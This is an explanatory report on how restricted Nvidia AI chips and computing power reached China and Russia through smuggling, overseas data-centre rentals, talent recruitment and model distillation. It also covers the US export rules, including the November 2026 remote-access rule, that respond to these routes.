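Malaysia's government is not known to have taken part in the trade. Before Malaysia began requiring export permits for American AI chips in 2025, re-exporting them might have broken only American law, so its customs officers had little reason to look. In November 2026 a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review past shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). By then, about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).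 Malaysia probably began to look closely at this profitable business only once the business itself was at risk.

### What C4ADS counted

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data from Southeast Asia. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one AI server.

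C4ADS also searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026, these institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 per chip. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies without recognised credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, so the Chinese state sometimes bought chips as well as letting the trade go on.

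The 50 shipments are worth about 0.4 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap, but the two results do not contradict each other. C4ADS counted a shipment only if the documents named a restricted chip. A smuggled shipment declared as "computer components" would be missing from its total but would still widen the gap that Juniewicz measured. Her method captures mislabelled servers but does not identify individual ones, and it may include lawful ones. C4ADS identifies specific goods and routes, but mainly those of exporters who were careless or did not think they had anything to hide. C4ADS says its total almost certainly understates the trade.

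### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power reached China illegally by the end of 2025. To compare different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, so the 400 A100s in the Janford case count as 126. It began by listing the publicly alleged cases.

| Alleged case | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | about 141,000 | US charges |
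| Megaspeed | about 111,000 | Press reports of missing chips |
| Aperia and Li Ming | about 15,600 | Singaporean charges |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea in the United States |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 126 | US charges |
| Five individual dealers | about 9,200 | Press interviews |

The evidence is strongest for some of the smallest cases. The guilty plea covers less than 1 per cent of the total of about 282,000, while Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent. Epoch AI treated those two as separate because they seemed to have different suppliers. If some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed, as prosecutors now allege, the list may count some chips twice.

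Epoch AI then made two estimates of the true total. For the first, it reduced the alleged total to allow for errors and failed deliveries, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling becomes known. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

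The median estimate of smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production, so smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the total at the low end and well over half at the high end. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI put at between 10 and 80 per cent. It based its central guess for that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch.

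Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 20,000 to 800,000 chips into China in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. These estimates support each other less than they appear to, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of dealers.

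The $3.2 billion trade gap is a partial check on Epoch AI's median estimate. At the prices in the Super Micro and Singapore cases, that sum would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth to a quarter of the median. If the median is right, the rest must have come by other routes or under other labels, which is plausible but unproven. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

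### Megaspeed

Megaspeed split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, in 2023, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Much of it came from Aivres, an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which is under US sanctions.

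Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 processors, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. This gap is the main reason for suspicion. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or with a lawful buyer, and Epoch AI said it was possible that none had been smuggled. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said that its checks had found no sign of diversion and that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China. C4ADS found a complex ownership structure with possible Chinese ties. Chinese customers could also have remotely used chips that stayed in Malaysia, which was generally lawful at the time.

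American officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) says that BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, 2026). The two departments replied eight days later that the Justice Department had taken over the criminal investigation. Both accounts could be partly true, since Commerce may have stopped its own work when Justice took the lead, but their statement does not address the lawyer's role.

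On 23 November BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Supplying them with any item under US export rules now requires a licence, which officials will refuse by default. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Prosecutors went further in the December indictment, describing Megaspeed as a customer in the Super Micro scheme, but they charged three individuals and no companies. Singapore has investigated Alice Huang over possible offences there, though not for espionage. Megaspeed has promised an audit of its restricted chips (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*), but the audit will prove little unless outsiders can check it.

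The case so far consists of serious suspicion, an administrative finding of risk and an allegation that no court has tested. State-backed investment in 7Road may link the Chinese government to Megaspeed, but it does not show that officials controlled what Megaspeed did with its chips. Singapore helped inspect Megaspeed, so it was not sheltering the company by June 2025.

Enforcement has grown. Between President Donald Trump's return to office and 17 November 2026, the Justice Department charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Fortune (2026) reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China in the year to May 2026. But $252 million of that came from Applied Materials, an American company that had sent chipmaking equipment to China through a South Korean subsidiary. Penalties for AI chips have been small compared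 with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case.

### AI servers for Russia

Russia has used the same Asian supply chain. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Trade records indicated that the servers had come to India from Malaysia. Each server can hold eight Nvidia H100s or similar chips, so the shipments may have included almost 9,000 chips. These would be far more useful for training AI models than the small modules in Russian drones.

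The records named the exporter, the product and the Russian buyers, which suggests that the company saw little need to hide the sales. India does not enforce American or European sanctions on Russia, and the exports probably broke no Indian law. India's government therefore seems to have tolerated this kind of trade, though there is no evidence that it arranged these sales. Malaysia more likely missed the diversion, because a sale to an Indian company would not have looked suspicious. The reported shipments end in August 2024, just before India's electronics sales to Russia collapsed, so the servers may have been part of the trade that the US warning to Indian banks stopped.

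Sellers have since advertised another route. WireScreen found Chinese resellers offering Nvidia servers to Russia. They claim to ship the servers from warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one said its stock came from Malaysia. These offers do not prove that any servers were delivered, and some of the sellers may not have any. But resellers of restricted chips advertise on public websites and in product catalogues, where the Chinese and Hong Kong authorities could find them as easily as WireScreen did.

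## Using chips abroad without importing them

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them into China. A foreign subsidiary can buy the chips and run them in another country, or the company can rent time on chips owned by a foreign data centre. It can train the same model either way, but until November 2026 American law usually required a licence to buy through a subsidiary and usually did not require one to rent.

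### Owning chips abroad and renting them

A company that owns chips through a subsidiary controls the servers, so it can decide who uses them, sell them, or illegally ship them to China. A company that rents contracts with an operator for a set number of chips for a set period. The operator keeps the servers and can cut the customer off.

In both arrangements, engineers in China send training data and programs to the data centre, over the network or on hard drives, and copy the finished model home when training ends. A model is a file of numbers called parameters. One with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under half an hour, leaving customs officers nothing to inspect.

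Rules written for shipments apply when a controlled item crosses a border or changes hands. If a Malaysian operator lawfully bought servers and later rented them to a Chinese customer, the only export was the original sale to the Malaysian company. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. BIS repeated this in 2014. It also held that a foreigner who used software on an American server without downloading it had not received an export.

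The United States already knew how to control the use of a computer. When it allowed the sale of a Cray supercomputer to India in the 1980s, it set conditions on who ran which programs. But those conditions applied only to that sale, and in 2009 few people expected that rented computing would become a way to build something as valuable as a large AI model.

### Training in Malaysia and Indonesia

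In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training a model. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, which would be about 2,400 chips if each server held eight.

That November, the newspaper reported that Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur that also supplied Megaspeed, had sold 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. The racks held about 2,300 chips, and the customer for their computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The deal involved four companies in three countries and apparently broke no export rule.

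Much larger companies have done the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, mostly under leases with non-Chinese operators. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the Wall Street Journal found a year later that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

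The total is hard to estimate because rentals leave no customs records. One indication is a Financial Times report from January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion abroad that year on computing for training models, compared with $5.5 billion on chips in China. ByteDance disputed the figures. At the server prices in the Super Micro and Singapore smuggling cases, $6.8 billion would have bought roughly 280,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents. The actual number would have been lower because some of the money would have gone on buildings, power and rent. Even so, one company's foreign computing could have been about half as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

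AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November 2026 rule. This suggests that the trade was large, but the figure does not measure Chinese rentals. The rule also introduced licences for all but American buyers in five countries, so some of the projects may have had no Chinese customers.

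### From the headquarters rule to the May 2026 guidance

The first American chip controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where a chip was going. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore buy chips that its parent could not. BIS closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Wherever the buyer was located, a seller now needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo.

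This headquarters rule covered owning chips but not renting them, because in a rental the operator is the one who buys the chips. BIS knew about this gap and requested public comments on how it might address cloud computing.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licensing scheme. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme but did not formally repeal it, so exporters could not be sure whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could again buy the chips without a licence.

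That month, BIS did warn that supplying chips to a cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew that a customer from an embargoed country would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training remained outside the rules.

The doubt about subsidiaries lasted a year, until 31 May 2026, when BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS argued that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had left it in place. BIS presented this as a clarification, so in its view sales to Chinese subsidiaries during that year had needed licences too. The guidance referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

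BIS was more lenient towards data centres that were already running. It let genuine operators that were otherwise following the rules keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice".

The headquarters requirement applies only to advanced chips and the computers that contain them. For other controlled goods, the foreign subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese company may still be able to buy what its parent cannot. A September 2025 rule extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by those on it, but the United States suspended the rule that November. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

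### The November 2026 rule

The rule on rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it, but said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

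BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law that lets it skip the usual advance notice (Derek Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The requirement depends on the customer's headquarters, so the data centre could be in Johor or Frankfurt. BIS will consider applications case by case.

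The rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it, according to Wiley Rein. A rental is still not an export in itself, but a chip now needs a licence if someone at its destination will rent it to a barred customer on a large scale. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule less exactly, as treating remote access as an export.

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP (speed multiplied by bit length). Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could have stayed below the limit by spreading a customer's training run over several buildings.

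A sender needs a licence only if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips are for such a data centre. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. Exporters, foundries and data centres must therefore investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule also covers indirect access, so a licence is still needed if a reseller stands between the data centre and the Chinese company.

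**Changes of use.** An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer, even if it took no part in the original export. No one can rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

The 90-day period for data centres already serving such customers above the threshold ends on 17 February 2027. For these data centres, the rule probably relies on a threat of future restrictions because chips that stay in place with the same customer involve no new shipment or change of use. Some goods already in transit when the rule took effect have about a month to arrive.

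The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which select the products or videos people see, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. This is a large exemption for Chinese shopping and social media companies. It will also be hard to police, since the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next. An operator can find out who owns a customer more easily than what the customer is computing.

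Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for a customer with no link to China. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but Stan says the exemption depends on monthly reports. This part of the rule mainly addresses smuggling, because it lets American officials examine the first sale.

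The November rule also tightens the January 2025 foundry rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and chip packaging companies now have fewer ways to clear a design from a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. That would make it harder for a designer with a hidden customer, as Sophgo apparently had in Huawei, to use a factory abroad.

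**Penalties for countries.** BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips or lower their status in the American export system. It may also blacklist the companies and people involved. The word "tolerate" suggests that BIS does not mean to punish governments that smugglers deceive.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

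At about 15,800 TPP per H100, 12 million TPP equals roughly 760 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed many countries 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to about 50,000 high-end chips. That also works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, which confirms the H100 rating.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips that reach 12 million TPP |
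|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,400 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 330 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 60,000 | 200 |

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold falls with each generation. At Nvidia's advertised speeds, 60 to 90 of its Rubin chips, or roughly one rack, would be enough. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia came to about seven times the threshold. The 300 rented servers in Malaysia came to about three times the threshold if each held eight H100s.

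To estimate what a customer could train just below the limit, take 12 million TPP of H100s for 90 days:

- Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.
- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Large training runs often achieve around 40 per cent of a chip's top speed, so the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the best use of a fixed amount of computing is about 20 tokens per parameter.
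- A model with *N* parameters therefore needs about 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations. Setting this equal to 2.3 × 10²⁴ gives about 140 billion parameters, trained on 2.8 trillion tokens.

Such a model would be useful but well behind the leading ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. 760 chips provide about 1.64 million chip-hours in 90 days, so they would need about five months to do the same work. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took about 16 times as many operations as the model in this example would.

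The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A customer that kept the chips for a year could do four times as much computing and train a model twice as large. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, can in principle double the speed of an H100. The B300's high TPP comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers, so 200 of them would do only about two-thirds as much 16-bit work as 760 H100s.

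The threshold therefore does more to prevent companies from training a leading model than from using one. A few hundred chips are enough to adapt an existing model to a new task or run it for many users. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train more at home and run their finished models abroad.

### Objections from operators, lawyers and host countries

Data centre operators object to the cost of checking customers. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026), published before the rule came out, expected it to increase compliance work for operators in Southeast Asia. The provision on linked data centres makes this harder for a company with many sites, which may have to count them together or separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry use the comment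 period to challenge the threshold and the way the rule adds sites together. One reply is that a limit for each building would be easy to avoid, and that an operator renting out hundreds of expensive chips can afford to find out who its customer is.

The commercial effects began well before the February deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Companies seem to have been more cautious than the rule required, since it allows them to apply for licences. Their caution makes the rule more effective against China, but it also hurts operators with no Chinese customers.

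The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The objection is reasonable because BIS had said for years that cloud computing was outside its rules. An operator that relied on those opinions has a fair claim to be treated differently from a smuggler. BIS answers that the new control is a "logical extension" of existing ones, since a company that may not buy a chip without a licence should not be able to use thousands of them without one. This is a good argument for changing the rule, but it does not show that past rentals were illegal.

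Parekh objects more broadly that the United States largely chose the rental system it is now closing, and for good reasons. Rented chips stayed outside China, where an operator could switch them off, and the income went to American companies and their partners. Chinese companies that cannot rent these chips have more reason to buy from Huawei. But switching off the chips does not recover a model that the customer has already copied home, so an operator's control is most useful before a training run ends.

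Washington's policy can also look inconsistent, because since January 2026 it has been willing to consider sales of the H200 to China itself. But the text in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that customers in the United States receive for use there, and requires the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users. Under the November rule, a large rental abroad also needs a licence, and BIS will consider both sales and rentals case by case. Previously, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy 1,000 H200s but not to rent them in Malaysia, so the two policies are now closer.

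The five named countries have a different complaint. Their own cloud companies, even those that have done nothing wrong, need licences for chips that American competitors in the same city can import without one. The smuggling cases give the United States some reason to single out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but there is much less public evidence about Brazil. Singapore first said that it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. That warning puts host governments between two large trading partners.

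In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years". One large gap remains. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The headquarters requirement applies only outside the country, and a chip that never leaves has not been exported. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access and could cover such data centres, but the bill has not become law.

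## Moving know-how, people and trained models

A licensing officer can count the chips in a shipment or a rented data centre. Tracking what an engineer knows is much harder, and so is tracking a trained model, which anyone with access can copy as a file. But knowledge can also be hard to use. Libya received a warhead design from the Khan network and never came close to building a bomb.

### Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design

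The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or ...", a definition that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that written instructions leave out, sometimes because nobody can put it into words.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked how much building nuclear weapons depends on such skill. They studied the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, interviewed American weapons designers and compared the programmes of later nuclear states. The founders of Los Alamos knew the physics and expected the rest to be fairly easy. Their first plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working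 on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

In the period the interviews covered, designers had powerful computers and decades of test data, but they said their programs left out important physics and they relied on judgment to fill the gaps. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the study, reports that one designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed.

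Countries that tried to copy a bomb also had trouble. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American weapon, but they needed four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 Britain planned an atomic research staff of fewer than 400, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and a later programme would have to rediscover much of what they knew.

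MacKenzie and Spinardi raised several objections to their own argument. The designers were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress experience that only testing could provide. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. Most of the designers had worked only on advanced weapons, and simpler ones may need less judgment. The length of a national programme is also weak evidence, because it includes time spent producing uranium or plutonium. Every foreign programme they studied seems to have succeeded in its first test, which would be surprising if the missing skills were very hard to recreate.

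An American experiment in the 1960s is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because it involved designing a bomb but not building one, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found that most of the difficulty lay in the building. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design.

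In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it. He adds that skills can be built into equipment. Copying DNA in a laboratory once required a technician with "golden hands", and now requires a machine that any laboratory can buy. Chipmaking skills have also been built into machines, which is one reason controls on those machines matter so much.

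### Hiring chip engineers

Liang Mong-song was a senior researcher at TSMC in Taiwan until 2009 and later joined its South Korean rival Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's supreme court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. The ruling could only delay his use of what he knew. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and about two years later SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, a generation it had struggled to reach. Liang was not the only reason, because SMIC also had imported machines and thousands of other engineers.

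Taiwan has since made it a crime to take its most important chip technology abroad, and it investigates Chinese companies that recruit there without permission. In March 2025 its investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to disguise a recruiting office in Taiwan. The Samoan company served the same purpose as a front company in a smuggling case, although no goods moved.

In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks to the company. Prosecutors said that one of them had copied hundreds of production steps by hand before leaving Samsung, and that CXMT then adapted the process to its own equipment. If so, CXMT had both the instructions and people who had used them, a combination Soviet bomb designers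 lacked.

The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian former employee to three years in prison for sharing chip technology with Russia. China's recruitment has probably had more effect. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had helped to build a prototype machine in Shenzhen. Recruits could receive signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. The project also used parts from older ASML machines.

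Most job moves involve no crime. Courts can punish an engineer for taking documents, but not for being good at the work. Since October 2022, the United States has also required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Many left their jobs there within days. The United States cannot impose this rule on a Taiwanese or Korean engineer with no American ties.

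### China's progress in lithography

The Shenzhen prototype uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer patterns than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used in older machines. It had produced EUV light but no working chips when Reuters reported on it. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described China's EUV prototype as having made no working chips.

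In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports an output of 15 watts, whereas ASML's commercial machines use several hundred. The company expects to sell it in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspected that such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its controls were pointless.

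China is further ahead with DUV. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had begun mass-producing immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, for delivery to major chipmakers that year. Just six weeks earlier, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) had suggested the mid-2030s as a starting point for forecasts of Chinese immersion machines, and the late 2030s for commercial-scale EUV. The July report does not necessarily refute that forecast. James puts Chinese lithography production at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML, and it is not yet clear how well the new machines work in a factory.

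Low and colleagues explain why China could not build an EUV machine just by hiring ASML's engineers. The machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. An engineer who knows how to align a mirror may not know how to make one. China would have to recreate the skills of many companies, much as the Soviet Union had to create an atomic industry before it could use Fuchs's documents.

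### AI researchers, and teaching as an export

AI developers publish far more than chipmakers do, and Chinese researchers have long worked with American companies. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 four of its researchers published a method for training much deeper neural networks, and the method became standard worldwide. Two of them moved to Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that the United States blacklisted in 2019, and another went to Facebook. The laboratory trained people for both countries, and export controls did not apply to the method because it was public.

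American law can treat teaching as an export. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer on its staff, it has made a "deemed export" to China and may need a licence. The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines the country, so a Chinese national who has become Canadian counts as Canadian. The rule exempts published information, ordinary university courses and research that scientists intend to publish. American universities can therefore teach machine learning to a Chinese doctoral student without an export licence.

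Tighter rules on students would do less now than they might have in the past. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Researchers can now learn much of the tacit knowledge of AI development without leaving China. Restrictions would also leave the United States with fewer researchers, because many foreign students stay.

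### Published and stolen models

Unlike a bomb design or a chip recipe, a trained model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable computers. Its parameters, or weights, result from the developers' skill, but a recipient can use them without that skill. Developing a better model still takes experienced people.

The simplest way to get a model is to download one that its developer has published. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at military institutes, had adapted a published model from the American company Meta for military use. Meta's terms forbade this, but the company had no practical way to take the model back. American companies also use strong models that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published.

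Theft is a greater concern for models that developers keep private. Meta at first released its 2023 model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted it publicly online. A spy would have more reason to keep a theft secret, so the public record probably understates the problem. In the best-documented espionage case, a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing files on the company's AI chips and the software that runs them, though not model weights. Ding had been setting up his own AI company in China.

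### Copying a model's abilities from its outputs

A company can also train its own model on another model's answers to a large number of questions, a process called distillation. This requires only access to the service, not a stolen model file. Developers often distill their own models, but most forbid customers from distilling them to build competing ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and hiding its access behind intermediaries. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic, which does not sell to China, said the companies had gone through services that resell access. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in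 a memo that organisations, mainly Chinese ones, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. China rejected the charge.

Anthropic gives the most specific evidence. It says it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment and usage patterns, and information from other firms, and that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Outsiders cannot check this without the account records. Both American companies also compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip controls. DeepSeek's researchers have said they did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages they used contained some.

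Distillation can work. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly answers from its own R1 model. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which would be more than enough for similar training, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That smaller number might improve particular skills, but it could not explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do. The models also learned from trillions of words of other text, and DeepSeek needed its own engineers and chips for that training.

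### The American control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, contained the first American export control specifically on model weights. Under the rule, issued in January 2025, a company would have needed a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. About 33,000 H100s could do that many operations in 90 days, on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for 760 chips. Officials would normally have refused licences to send weights outside the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. Companies based in those places could have moved weights to most other countries without a licence if they met security requirements.

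The rule would also have covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. A Chinese company that trained a large enough model in Malaysia would have needed an American licence to copy its weights to China. Few rented clusters would have been big enough for this to matter in 2025. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would have taken about a year and a half to train a model large enough to need a licence. BIS would have struggled to detect the copying.

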